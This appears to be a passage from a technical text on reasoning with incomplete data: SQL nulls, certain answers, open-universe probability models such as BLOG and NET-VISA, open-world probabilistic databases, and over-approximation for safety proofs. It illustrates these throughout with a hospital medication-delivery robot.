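A condition in SQL can be true, false or unknown, and comparing anything with a null gives unknown. "Not unknown" is unknown. "Unknown and false" is false, "unknown or true" is true, and every other combination with an unknown is unknown. A query keeps a row only if its condition is true. The doctor's query therefore runs as follows:

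1. The inner query compares each drug in the allergy table with penicillin. The result is true for Ana's row and unknown for Dev's.
2. The inner query keeps only the row whose condition is true, so the list contains only Ana.
3. The outer query checks whether each patient is absent from the list. This is false for Ana and true for Ben, Cora and Dev.

Step 2 drops Dev's row as if the comparison had been false. NOT IN then returns true for him, rather than unknown, because he is not on the list. Negation as failure gives a wrong answer about Dev in much the same way.

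A null in the other column has the opposite effect. Suppose the table also has a row (NULL, penicillin), because an old note mentions a penicillin allergy but not the patient's name. The list now contains Ana and a null. Ben is not Ana, but he may be the unnamed patient, so the whole condition is unknown and the query leaves him out. *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) explains that NOT IN returns nothing if the list contains a null. The empty answer is correct here, since the note could be about anyone on the ward.

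SQL can also omit correct answers. Suppose a query asks for patients allergic either to penicillin or to some other drug. Dev belongs in the answer whatever the null stands for, but both comparisons are unknown for his row, so the query returns only Ana. In *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, Guagliardo and Libkin show both kinds of error in a bookshop's records. After they replace one order number with a null, a query for customers who never ordered anything returns a customer who has paid for an unidentified order.

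### Completions and certain answers

To call an answer wrong, we need a definition of a right one. A *completion* of a table replaces each null with an actual value. If the pharmacy stocks only penicillin, ibuprofen and paracetamol, the allergy table with Dev's row has three completions:

| Dev's null stands for | Patients not allergic to penicillin |
|---|---|
| penicillin | Ben, Cora |
| ibuprofen | Ben, Cora, Dev |
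| paracetamol | Ben, Cora, Dev |

A *certain answer* is one that the query returns on every completion, so the certain answers are Ben and Cora. Dev is only a *possible answer*, meaning that the query returns him on at least one completion.

These completions fill in nulls but add no rows. For tables that may also be missing rows, *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) defines a completion as any full table that contains the filled-in rows. One such table includes (Ben, penicillin) and another includes (Cora, penicillin), so the query has no certain answers. Declaring that the table has a row for every allergy of the interviewed patients rules out these additions and makes Ben and Cora certain answers again.

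However, the modeller's closure rule for interviewed patients now implies that Dev isn't allergic to penicillin, because the nurse has interviewed him and no row links him to it. This conclusion is unjustified, since the null in his row could stand for penicillin. Comparing the number of rows with the number of allergies he reported doesn't reveal the problem, because both are one. The modeller has to exclude from the rule any patient with a null in the drug column.

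Nutt and Razniewski point out in *Completeness of Queries over SQL Databases* that nulls are also ambiguous, since a null can mean either that a value exists but is unknown or that there is no value. A clerk might enter (Ben, NULL) to record that Ben has no allergies. If the robot reads this null as an unknown drug, it will not bring Ben penicillin. If it reads every null as "none", it may bring penicillin to Dev. The form therefore needs separate entries for "unknown drug" and "no known allergies".

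The definition of certain answers can also leave out rows that contain nulls. If a doctor asks for all allergies, the only certain answer is (Ana, penicillin), because Dev's row is different in each completion. Guagliardo and Libkin therefore use a broader definition that allows nulls in answers. Under their definition, the row (Dev, NULL) counts as certain because, whatever value replaces the null, the filled-in row is in the answer on that completion.

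### Codd tables, labelled nulls and conditional tables

Imieliński and Lipski (1984), in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, compared three ways to record unknown values. They named the simplest, the Codd table, after Edgar Codd, who introduced the relational model. Each null in it stands for some unknown value, and the table doesn't record whether two nulls stand for the same value.

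Suppose Dev got his rash from tablets in an unlabelled box, and somebody has put the same tablets in the robot's tray. With *labelled nulls*, the modeller can write (Dev, x) in the allergy table and x in the list of the tray's contents. Nobody knows what x is, but the tray certainly contains a drug Dev is allergic to. SQL has only one NULL, and "NULL = NULL" is unknown, so a query for dangerous drugs in the tray returns no warning. In *On the Codd Semantics of SQL Nulls*, Guagliardo and Libkin say that researchers usually neglect this difference between SQL and the theory.

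A *conditional table* also attaches a condition to each row. In Imieliński and Lipski's example, either Smith in London or Brown in New York supplies nails, but not both. Two rows are enough to record the information in the nurse's stained note, that Ben or Cora is allergic to penicillin: (Ben, penicillin) if x ≠ 2, and (Cora, penicillin) if x ≠ 1. If x is 1, only Ben is allergic; if x is 2, only Cora is; and if x has any other value, both are.

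A query on a conditional table can return another conditional table. With Dev's row written as (Dev, x) and no note about Ben or Cora, the doctor's query returns:

| Patient | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ben | always |
| Cora | always |
| Dev | x ≠ penicillin |

This is more useful than a bare list because the nurse can see what she has to find out about Dev. Imieliński and Lipski proved that, if no rows are missing, conditional tables can represent the result of any query in relational algebra, the set of operations at the core of SQL. But the conditions become complicated as the program combines tables, and checking whether a condition always holds is hard in general. Imieliński and Lipski considered the system mainly of theoretical interest. Green and Tannen later extended it with probabilities in *Models for Incomplete and Probabilistic Information*.

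### Queries without negation

For some queries, a program can find the certain answers by treating each labelled null as an ordinary value that differs from all the others. Database researchers call this *naive evaluation*. It is exact for *positive* queries, which use "and", "or" and "there is" but no negation, not even "not equal".

A positive query can require two entries to be equal but never to differ, and equal entries stay equal when real values replace the nulls, so every answer that naive evaluation finds is certain. Naive evaluation also finds every certain answer. A certain answer must appear in the query's result on every completion, including one that replaces each null with a new value that occurs nowhere else, and on that completion the query gives the same result as naive evaluation.

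The converse assumes an unlimited supply of values. If the pharmacy stocks only penicillin and paracetamol, Dev is certainly allergic to one of them, but naive evaluation doesn't return him when somebody asks who is allergic to either drug. Imieliński and Lipski showed that with a limited supply of values, naive evaluation still returns only certain answers, though it may miss some.

Gheerbrant, Libkin and Sirangelo show in *When is Naïve Evaluation Possible?* that when rows may be missing, naive evaluation is exact for a yes-or-no question in first-order logic only if the question is equivalent to a positive one. When only values are missing, it also works for some rules about "every" row, according to Libkin (2016) in *Constrained Validity and Querying Uncertain Data*. "Every drug that a doctor ordered is in the tray" is such a rule, provided that the list of orders has no missing rows.

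### The cost of negation

Suppose the pharmacy keeps 20 drugs in cabinets, but nobody has recorded which cabinet each drug is in. Certain pairs of drugs must not share a cabinet. An inspector asks:

*Do two incompatible drugs share a cabinet, or is some drug in a cabinet other than A, B and C?*

The answer is certainly yes if no arrangement in A, B and C keeps all the incompatible drugs apart. Checking whether such an arrangement exists is the problem of colouring a map or network with three colours, for which no fast general method is known. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, arrangements to consider. If the question lacked its second half, which contains the negation "other than", naive evaluation would return no at once, because each drug might be in a cabinet of its own.

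Deciding whether an answer is certain is coNP-complete in general if only values are missing. A single completion can show that an answer isn't certain, but confirming that it is certain can require checking exponentially many. Libkin notes that if rows may also be missing, no algorithm can find the certain answers to every first-order query. SQL evaluates queries so fast that it provably cannot compute certain answers for all of them, as Guagliardo and Libkin point out.

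### Rewriting the query

A program can still find *some* of the certain answers quickly by rewriting the query. Guagliardo and Libkin translate each query Q into two others. Q⁺ returns only certain answers, and Q? covers everything that might be an answer. If Q returns the rows that are in one result but not in another, Q⁺ keeps each row that is certainly in the first and doesn't match any row that might be in the second. Two rows match if some choice of values for their nulls makes them equal.

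For the doctor's question, this changes only the last line:

```
SELECT name FROM Patients
WHERE name NOT IN
  (SELECT patient FROM Allergies
   WHERE drug = 'penicillin' OR drug IS NULL)
```

The inner list now contains Ana and Dev, so the query returns Ben and Cora. An earlier translation, from Libkin's *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers* (2016), gave the same guarantee but had to build tables of all possible combinations of values. When Guagliardo and Libkin tried it, some queries ran out of memory on databases with fewer than 1,000 rows.

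The rewritten query can miss certain answers. Suppose the doctor asks who can take at least one of penicillin and paracetamol. Dev's null stands for only one drug, so he can certainly take at least one of them. But the rewritten query checks each drug separately, and Dev fails both checks. Here the missed answer makes no difference to what the robot can do, because it couldn't tell which of the two drugs to bring him.

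### Measuring wrong answers and running time

Guagliardo and Libkin (2016), in *Making SQL Queries Correct on Incomplete Databases*, tested how often SQL gives wrong answers and how much time the rewriting adds. They used TPC-H, a standard benchmark modeled on a company's records of customers, orders and suppliers. Few of its queries contain negation, so they added typical textbook queries that do. They also had to insert the nulls themselves. *Research Directions for Principles of Data Management* (2017) notes that standard benchmarks tend to ignore incomplete data.

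To count wrong answers, the researchers randomly replaced between 0.5 and 10 per cent of the values with nulls, wherever the benchmark's rules allowed them. They generated 100 databases for each rate and ran each query five times on each database, with different parameters. Computing all the certain answers would have taken too long, so they used databases about a thousand times smaller than the benchmark's usual minimum and wrote a program for each query to detect some of the wrong answers. Their figures are therefore lower bounds. Every query gave wrong answers, even with 0.5 per cent nulls, and in extreme cases nearly all the answers were wrong.

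For running time they used databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes, the smallest with almost 9 million rows, and null rates of 1 to 5 per cent. The rewritten queries fell into three groups:

| Queries | Running time compared with ordinary SQL |
|---|---|
| Half of those tested | less than 4 per cent longer |
| Some whose ordinary answers were nearly all wrong | could be over 1,000 times shorter |
| Some with complicated joins of large tables | about twice as long at 1 gigabyte, four times at 10 |

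The large speed-ups occurred because the rewritten query could quickly detect that there were no certain answers, whereas the original kept computing wrong ones. On the small databases, the rewritten queries also returned every certain answer that ordinary SQL had found, though the researchers can't guarantee this in general.

The researchers chose queries with negation, so their finding that every query gave wrong answers doesn't extend to positive queries, for which SQL returns only certain answers. They also placed the nulls at random. In a hospital, nulls are probably more common in the records of confused patients and emergency admissions, so the hospital should repeat the test on its own records.

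### Later work

Console and colleagues describe an alternative that takes less computation, *almost certainly true answers*, which are correct with probability 1 on a randomly chosen completion. This is a poor standard for the robot. If Dev's null is equally likely to be any of 500 drugs, the probability that he can safely have penicillin is 99.8 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of possible values grows. Dev would therefore count as almost certainly safe, although penicillin is much more likely to have caused his rash than most drugs are.

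*Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* (Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2022) surveyed database practitioners and concluded that foundational research on nulls was "misdirected" and dealt mostly with problems of limited practical relevance. *Querying Incomplete Data* (2023) takes a more practical approach and looks for queries whose certain answers an ordinary database system can compute once the queries are rewritten.

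*Time to Move on* (2026) argues that databases don't need nulls, and that two truth values can express everything SQL expresses with three. One alternative is to split a table into several, linked by row numbers, so that a missing value is a missing entry. Dev's allergy would then have a row number but no drug entry. This removes the three-valued logic but doesn't prevent the doctor's mistake, because a query for patients without a recorded penicillin allergy still returns Dev.

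Nulls can also invalidate a proof about queries. *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?* (2026) gives an example from a family tree. One query returns each parent and child where the child has a child. Another returns each parent and child where the parent has a child, which is always true. On complete data, the second query returns everything the first does. But if Alice's parent is unknown and Alice has a son, only the first query returns the pair (NULL, Alice), because the second compares the unknown parent with itself. A modeller who has proved that a safety check catches every dangerous order on complete tables has to prove it again for tables with nulls. The paper's method does this with up to 2ⁿ small test databases, where n is the number of variables that can be null without affecting a join.

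Two other papers from 2026, *Database Querying under Missing Values Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* and *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms*, take into account why values are missing. The second cites earlier findings that certain answers are often too pessimistic and possible answers too permissive. Patients on the ward may be less likely to remember a drug they took as small children, in which case an unknown drug is more likely to be one that doctors often give to children. This could help a doctor decide which allergy test to order first, but it wouldn't prove that Dev can have penicillin.

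### Which error a safety check can tolerate

The modeller can accept some wrong answers, some missed answers or a long computation. Guagliardo and Libkin consider wrong answers worse than missed ones because a wrong answer is "an outright lie", whereas a missed answer only hides part of the truth. They acknowledge that the opposite view has merits. For a safety check, the choice depends on how the robot uses the answer.

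If the robot delivers penicillin to everyone on a list, a wrong name can cause harm, while a missing name causes a delay and a call to the nurse. The robot should therefore use Q⁺, which returns Ben and Cora. If the list instead names patients who must *not* have penicillin, a missing name can cause harm, so the robot should use Q?, which returns Ana and Dev. Like an over-approximation of a system's behaviour, this list may include extra names but must not omit anyone who belongs on it.

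It may be feasible to compute exact certain answers on a small ward. With one null and 500 drugs, there are 500 completions, which a program can check one by one, but with three nulls there are 125 million. If the robot runs out of time before checking them all, it should refuse the delivery.

Counting needs separate care because a dose limit depends on the largest possible number of doses. Suppose a patient may have at most four doses of paracetamol a day, and Ben's record for today shows three doses of paracetamol and one of an unknown drug, so he has had either three or four doses of paracetamol. Guagliardo and Libkin report that for positive queries a program can efficiently find the smallest number of times a row occurs in the answer, but checking whether the largest number stays below a limit is coNP-complete, even for a query that just returns a stored table. If every null is independent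 of the others, however, the robot can count every dose that might have been paracetamol. It counts four for Ben and withholds the next dose.

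## Allowing for objects nobody has listed

Suppose the robot has checked that its next round is safe for Ana, Ben, Cora and Dev. To conclude that the round is safe for *every* patient on the ward, it needs another premise:

∀x (Patient(x) → x = Ana ∨ x = Ben ∨ x = Cora ∨ x = Dev)

This is *domain closure*, the assumption that the named objects are all the objects there are, applied here to patients. It is false if the night staff moved a woman from the emergency department into a spare bed and haven't registered her yet. The robot might then leave penicillin on a bed it treats as empty. Filling in every null in the allergy table wouldn't help, because she isn't on the list of patients.

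*Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015) gives a small example in which Bill is the father of William and of Junior, and the question is how many children Bill has. A database returns two because it assumes both domain closure and unique names. Without those assumptions, Bill could have any number of children from one upwards, since William and Junior may be the same person and Bill may have other children.

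If a modeller deletes the domain closure premise, a program can no longer check a rule about all patients by going through a list. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) adds a few generic names to the known ones to stand for unlisted objects, so domain closure is the special case with no extra names. The number of extra names is the theory's rank, the deepest nesting of quantifiers in any of its formulas. For the rule "no two patients have the same identity number", which quantifies over two patients, the program would add two generic patients and check every pair.

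### An urn with an unknown number of balls

The generic names allow for unlisted patients but don't indicate how likely they are to exist. An *open-universe probability model* does, by assigning probabilities to possible worlds that contain different objects. Such models are still unusual. According to *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023), languages that combine logic with probability typically fix a finite set of objects in advance.

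Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced a language for open-universe models in *BLOG*, whose name is short for Bayesian logic. A BLOG model describes a random process that builds a world step by step. *Number statements* add objects to the world, and *dependency statements* set the values of random functions, such as the colour of each ball. The standard example is an urn with an unknown number of balls. Somebody draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again, but misreads the colour 20 per cent of the time. Wu (2009) goes through the full model in a seminar talk. In simplified notation, it is:

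```
#Ball        ~ Poisson(6)
TrueColor(b) ~ blue 0.5, green 0.5
BallDrawn(d) ~ uniform over all balls
ObsColor(d)  ~ TrueColor(BallDrawn(d)) 0.8, the other colour 0.2
```

The first line is a number statement. It gives the number of balls a Poisson distribution with mean 6, so there is no upper limit on how many balls there could be. The other lines are dependency statements. Given the observed colours, a program can estimate the number of balls and the probability that two draws produced the same ball.

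KU Leuven's *Urn-ball Model with Poisson Prior* includes a version small enough to solve by hand. The urn contains one, two, three or four balls with equal probability, each ball is green with probability 0.1, and nobody misreads a colour. Two draws both produce green. If there are N balls, the second draw picks the same ball as the first with probability 1/N. The chance of two greens is 0.1 if it is the same ball and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it isn't. For two balls, this makes ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.055. Dividing each chance by the sum of all four gives the probabilities after the draws:

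| Balls in the urn | Chance of two greens | Probability before the draws | Probability after the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 25% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.055 | 25% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.040 | 25% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.0325 | 25% | 14% |

Green balls are rare, so after two green draws the probability that the same ball came up twice rises from 52 to 92 per cent.

The answer can depend heavily on the number statement. In the first urn, ten draws that all look blue are about nine times as likely with one ball as with six, so if every number of balls is equally likely at the start, one ball is much more probable than six after the draws. But the Poisson distribution makes six balls about eleven times as likely as one before any draws, so six remains slightly more probable afterwards.

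Suppose past headcounts on the ward found an average of one unregistered patient per 20 counts. The modeller could give the number of unregistered patients a Poisson distribution with mean 0.05. If 10 per cent of patients are allergic to penicillin, the number who are both unregistered and allergic has mean 0.005, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.005), or about 0.5 per cent. Domain closure would make this chance zero. A guarantee that only bounds the probability of harm can use the 0.5 per cent figure, provided the headcounts were accurate and tonight is typical.

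### Probabilities over worlds with different objects

It isn't obvious that a model can assign consistent probabilities when one world has three objects and another has thirty. Russell's example has between one and three geological fault regions, each with up to four houses. Each region either has an earthquake or doesn't, and each house may have a burglary, a sounding alarm, both or neither. A region with h houses can therefore be in 2 × 4ʰ states, and adding these up for h from 0 to 4 gives 682 possible states per region. With one, two or three regions, there are 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 possible worlds.

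The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of the random choices that built it. This works only if each world can be built in exactly one way, since otherwise its probability would be the sum over all the ways. BLOG ensures this by identifying every object by its origin, for example "the third house in the second region".

Models with no upper limit on the number of objects raise another difficulty, because one variable can depend on infinitely many others. *First-Order Probabilistic Languages* (Milch and Russell, 2007) gives the example of a citation in a scientific paper. The citation's text depends on the title of the cited publication, and there are infinitely many publications it could be. In an ordinary Bayesian network, a graph that links each variable to the variables it depends on, the text would have infinitely many incoming links, and the usual theorems don't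 guarantee that such a network defines a probability distribution. But once the cited publication is fixed, only its title affects the text. BLOG therefore attaches a condition to each link and counts the link only when the condition holds.

Wu states the resulting theorem. A model defines exactly one distribution if it has at most countably many variables and if, in every possible world, each variable can get its value after finitely many steps, with each step depending only on earlier ones. No program can decide for every model whether such conditions hold, but Russell notes that passing certain simple tests guarantees that they do.

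A program can then estimate answers without ever constructing a complete world:

1. It starts with an empty world and samples one variable at a time, choosing only variables whose distribution the earlier choices have settled.
2. It stops when the evidence and the query both have values.
3. It discards the sample if the sampled evidence differs from the real evidence, and otherwise records the value of the query.
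4. It repeats this many times. The share of the kept samples that give a particular answer is the estimate of that answer's probability.

This method is simple but wasteful. For the small urn with two green draws, the program would discard about 94 per cent of its samples. A faster method takes a random walk through partial worlds, sometimes adding or removing an object. Russell reports that it converges to the correct answer for any well-formed BLOG model, but in 2015 he still considered general-purpose inference too slow for most real applications.

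*Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012) explains one cause of the slowness. BLOG's default method proposed new values without considering the evidence, so it rejected most of them. Gibbs sampling avoids this by weighing all the values of a variable against the evidence, but the usual version assumes that every world has the same variables. In the paper's radar example, an unidentified aircraft has a rotor length only if it is a helicopter. If the program currently assumes the aircraft is a plane, it has no rotor length to use in assessing whether it is a helicopter. The paper's algorithm keeps the variables that exist under both assumptions, builds a separate partial world for each assumption, and chooses between the two. This made inference substantially faster on several test cases.

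Some other languages give unreliable answers when the number of objects changes. Milch and Russell describe a model of researchers, 20 per cent of whom are brilliant, in which weights link a researcher's brilliance to the acceptance of each paper. The weights are correct for a researcher with one paper, but for a researcher with two they reduce the probability of brilliance to about 6 per cent before anyone knows whether the papers were accepted. BLOG avoids this because it uses conditional probabilities instead of weights. A modeller can test for this fault by adding an irrelevant patient and checking whether any answers change.

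### Two records that may both be Dev's

A model that allows for unlisted objects must also allow two descriptions to refer to the same object. Pasula, Marthi and colleagues studied this problem, called *identity uncertainty*, in *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching* (2002), using citations, because authors cite the same publication in different formats and with different mistakes. For example, Russell reports that in 2002 the citation index CiteSeer listed over 120 distinct books by him and his co-author Peter Norvig.

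The researchers modelled how citations are produced. In their model, there are unknown numbers of researchers and publications, and each citation refers to one publication. Its text gives the authors' names and the title, possibly with errors. Given only the texts, the program infers which publications exist and which citations refer to each. Russell reports that the error rate was two to three times lower than CiteSeer's on four standard test sets. When several citations refer to the same paper, each helps the program interpret the others, because the title and authors must be the same for all of them.

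Similarly, the hospital may have two records for Dev. His current one gives his name as Dev Rao and his date of birth as 3 May 1961, and it lists an allergy to an unknown drug. An old record for a "D. Rao", born on 5 March 1961, lists an allergy to penicillin. A clerk may have swapped the day and the month. Suppose that, before anyone compares the details, the chance that this old record is Dev's is 1 in 10,000. If it is his, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a clerk would abbreviate the name and swap the date like this. If it belongs to someone else, suppose the chance of that name is 1 in 100 and the chance of that date is 1 in 20,000. The two explanations then compare as follows:

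| Explanation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient | 1/10,000 × 1/100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Different patients | 9,999/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/20,000 | about 1 in 2,000,000 |

The probability that both records are Dev's is about 67 per cent, which is more than enough reason to withhold penicillin. But if the old record instead stated that D. Rao had taken penicillin safely, 67 per cent would be far too low to justify giving it to Dev. The hospital should therefore keep the records separate and store the probability with them. If a clerk merges them, the file will no longer show the uncertainty, and the robot will treat everything in the old record as a fact about Dev.

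### Detecting earthquakes and nuclear tests

The best-tested open-universe model is probably NET-VISA, which infers earthquakes and explosions from the signals of monitoring stations around the world. The stations help to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty isn't in force, but its preparatory commission was already operating the stations and a data centre provisionally in 2025, according to CTBTO (2025).

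Nobody can list the events in advance, and about 90 per cent of the detections that stations report are false alarms. NET-VISA's model has a random number of events in each time interval, each with a location, depth, time and magnitude. An event may produce a detection at any station, with a probability that depends on its magnitude, depth and distance from the station. Each station also produces false detections at its own rate. The program searches for the most probable set of events given all the detections.

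Seismologists test such software by comparing its automatic list of events with the list that human analysts produce after reviewing the signals. Russell reports that, of 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, the existing software missed 27.4 per cent and NET-VISA missed 11.1 per cent, a difference of roughly 4,400 events. In operation from July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA found 86 per cent of the events on the analysts' list, and the older software found 70 per cent.

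The analysts' list is an imperfect standard. Analysts start from the older software's results, which probably favours that software, while NET-VISA learns its probabilities from the lists they have reviewed. In the 2018–2019 comparison, 53 per cent of NET-VISA's events and 56 per cent of the older software's weren't on the analysts' list. Some of these events were real, since comparisons with dense regional networks showed that NET-VISA found up to 50 per cent more real events than the analysts' final lists contained. But a program that acted on every event in the automatic list would often be wrong.

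A treaty monitor also has to detect explosions in places where earthquakes are rare. NET-VISA assigns most of the probability of natural events to places where they have happened before, but it gives every location some probability. For North Korea's nuclear test in 2013, the unusual location contributed −12.7 to the event's score, compared with −4.4 for the most expected location in that year's data. The total score was 821.5, so the evidence from the stations easily outweighed the location. If the model had given the site a probability of zero, it could not have inferred an explosion there, however strong the evidence.

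Analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018 to find events that the older software missed. At first, it only supplemented that software. Miljanovic Tamarit (2023) still described it as moving "toward the operational use" in the title of a conference talk. NET-VISA relearns its probabilities every week, and experts worried that an error in this process could interrupt operations. Shashkin (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, presented a version that can learn from ten years of data instead of three months.

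### Giving every missing fact a small probability

A modeller working with a database may want something simpler than a model of how the world produces objects and evidence. A *probabilistic database* attaches a probability to each row, but usually gives every missing row a probability of zero. In 2016, Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck proposed *open-world probabilistic databases*, in which each missing fact may have any probability from zero to a chosen bound, λ. A query then returns a range of probabilities.

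Suppose a larger ward has 100 patients with no recorded penicillin allergy, the modeller sets λ at 0.01, and we query the probability that at least one of these patients is allergic. If every missing fact has probability zero, as in a closed table, the result is 0. If each has probability 0.01 and they are independent, the result is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The query therefore returns the range from 0 to 0.63.

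The upper end rises quickly with the number of missing facts, from about 10 per cent for ten facts to over 99 per cent for 500. To keep it below 1 per cent for 100 facts, the modeller would need a bound of about 0.0001.

The probability that someone is allergic also depends on whether the allergies are independent. If at most one of the 100 patients could have an allergy, a bound of 0.01 per patient would allow that probability to reach 1. If either all or none of the patients were allergic, that probability couldn't exceed 0.01. On a real ward, missing facts can share a cause, such as a failed data transfer that loses many rows at once.

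The bound is another premise that needs evidence. If the nurse interviews 300 randomly chosen patients with no recorded penicillin allergy and none is allergic, a bound of 0.01 is reasonable at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because a true rate of 1 per cent would produce that result only about 5 per cent of the time. A bound of 0.0001 would require roughly 30,000 interviews.

The modeller can narrow the range by adding constraints. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) develops this approach. For example, if the hospital has evidence that the expected number of missing penicillin allergies on the ward is at most 0.2, the chance that at least one is missing is at most 20 per cent, whether or not the omissions are independent.

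The calculation also needs a list of the 100 patients, so it doesn't cover the woman in the spare bed. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) and *Infinite Probabilistic Databases* (2020) extend the approach to infinitely many possible facts. Giving every missing fact the same fixed probability no longer works, because if infinitely many independent facts each had probability 0.01, infinitely many of them would certainly be true. The probabilities have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, so the modeller must decide which unlisted facts are less likely than others.

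### Types and causes nobody has declared

Open-universe models allow for unknown objects, but only of types the modeller has declared. A BLOG model with a type for patients can infer a fifth patient, but it can't infer visitors if it has no type for them. NET-VISA likewise began with seismic waves, and its developers had to add models before it could process sound travelling through air and water.

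Milch and Russell report that learning algorithms for these languages usually take the types, functions and relations as given. They cite McCarthy's remark that people explain their observations by hypothesising new objects and relations. In the citation example, a program might notice that certain phrases recur after the titles and introduce a new type for what people call conferences. Some programs could already form new types by grouping similar objects, but a person had to fix the role of those types in the model beforehand. The general problem was still open in 2007.

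An undeclared type can also lead a model to a wrong explanation. Suppose a visitor keeps taking penicillin from the robot's tray and handing it out, but the model allows only patients to remove drugs. If all the registered patients were asleep, the model will infer that there is probably an unregistered one. Each further disappearance makes this explanation more probable under the model, so the nurses search the spare beds for another patient and the visitor continues.

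The modeller can add a category for unexplained events, much as NET-VISA has one for false detections. A growing share of disappearances in this category is a sign that the model lacks a cause. But to calculate the risk to patients, the modeller also has to state how often an unexplained disappearance ends with somebody taking the drug, and nobody can estimate that from the disappearances alone.

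## Replacing defaults with bounds on what can happen

An open-universe model needs a probability for each kind of thing that nobody has listed. A safety proof can sometimes avoid these probabilities if the modeller lets the unlisted things happen at any time and proves that the robot is still safe. For example, if the robot drives safely whether or not drugs vanish from its tray, nobody has to estimate how often they vanish.

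We can therefore complete a world model either with a default, which removes every possibility that nobody has shown to occur, or with an *over-approximation*, which removes only the possibilities that someone has shown to be excluded. An over-approximation thus allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. In logical terms, a default selects some of a theory's models, while an over-approximation weakens the premises so that the theory has more models, ideally including the real ward.

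### Braking in a corridor

Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s when a parked trolley comes into view. The robot takes 0.5 seconds to react, and then brakes at a constant rate b. At speed v, it stops after a distance of

0.5v + v²/(2b)

At 2 m/s the first term is always 1 m. The second depends on what the modeller believes about the brakes:

| Braking | Stopping distance | Trolley 2 m away | Trolley 2.5 m away |
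|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s², the normal value | 1.67 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| at least 1.5 m/s², a bound | at most 2.33 m | may hit it | stops in time |
| 0.8 m/s², on a wet floor nobody foresaw | 3.5 m | hits it | hits it |

A modeller who uses defaults assumes normal braking because nobody has reported a problem, and concludes that a 2 m gap is enough. With the bound, the proof fails for 2 m, because the robot needs braking of at least 2 m/s² to stop in that distance and the bound allows for less. If worn brakes provide only 1.5 m/s², the default is wrong and the robot hits the trolley at 1 m/s. If the brakes are in good order, the failed proof is a false alarm, and the hospital may slow the robot down unnecessarily.

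A 2.5 m gap satisfies the bound, but after a cleaner mops the corridor, the robot hits the trolley at about 1.3 m/s. The proof was valid, but it assumed a braking deceleration of at least 1.5 m/s², which the robot could not achieve on the wet floor.

Bounds therefore don't solve the qualification problem, but they require the modeller to get a figure right instead of a list of obstacles. The lower bound of 1.5 on braking covers worn pads, a heavy load, a slight slope and any cause nobody has thought of, as long as their combined effect doesn't push braking below 1.5. A technician can also measure braking without knowing what affects it. With a default, the modeller has to think of each obstacle before the model can include it.

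### The containment condition

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of over-approximation called *abstract interpretation*, which they developed for analysing computer programs without running them. The analysis replaces exact states with descriptions, such as "the speed is between 0 and 2 m/s". Write γ(a) for the set of real states that fit description a, F for one step of the real system, and F# for the analysis's version of that step. The containment condition is:

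F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)), for every description a

If a real state fits the current description, the state after a real step must fit the next description. If the real starting state fits the first description, then by induction the real state fits the corresponding description after any number of steps. If no collision state fits any of these descriptions, the real system never collides.

For an example with intervals, suppose the robot's speed is between 1.8 and 2 m/s, its reaction time between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, and its braking between 1.5 and 3 m/s². The analysis only needs the endpoints:

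- The distance before braking is between 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.54 m and 2 × 0.5 = 1 m.
- The distance while braking is between 1.8²/(2 × 3) = 0.54 m and 2²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.33 m.
- The total is between 1.08 and 2.33 m.

These few calculations cover infinitely many combinations of speed, reaction time and braking.

Intervals can also bound the behavior of a program that runs forever. Suppose that in each cycle the control program raises the robot's speed by at most 0.1 m/s and never above 2 m/s. The robot starts at 0 m/s, and any cycle that begins with a speed between 0 and 2 m/s also ends with a speed in that range. The robot therefore never exceeds 2 m/s, however many cycles the program runs.

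Intervals can produce false alarms because they don't record how values are related. Suppose the robot tows a cart exactly 1 m behind it along a corridor. If the robot is between 1 and 10 m from the door, the cart is between 0 and 9 m from it. Subtracting the intervals puts the distance between them anywhere from −8 to 10 m. This range includes zero, so the analysis reports that the robot might collide with the cart. A description that records "the cart is 1 m behind" avoids the false alarm but needs more computation.

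A modeller can eliminate some false alarms this way, but no method eliminates them all. Cousot's overview *Abstract Interpretation* explains that the underlying problem is undecidable, so an analysis that always finishes and never misses an error must raise false alarms on some programs.

An over-approximation is a model that includes everything the robot could do in the ward, and possibly more. If the robot never hits anyone in the model, it never hits anyone in the ward. Only claims like this one, about everything the robot might do, are guaranteed to carry over. The robot may be able to reach Ana by noon in the model but not in the ward, because the model may contain a route that the ward lacks. A hospital might therefore plan the robot's route with defaults and then use an over-approximation to check that the route is safe.

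### Actions with several outcomes

A modeller can over-approximate an action by making it *nondeterministic*, listing several possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. After the robot tries to deliver a drug, the patient may have it, or it may still be in the tray or on the floor. A safety proof has to hold for all three outcomes.

The robot's own decisions need different treatment. If the robot can brake or swerve, its program only needs to pick a safe option. A modeller who confuses the two kinds of choice can prove something false. For example, if the model lets the robot's program decide whether a nurse steps aside, the program can avoid every collision in the model by having her step aside each time.

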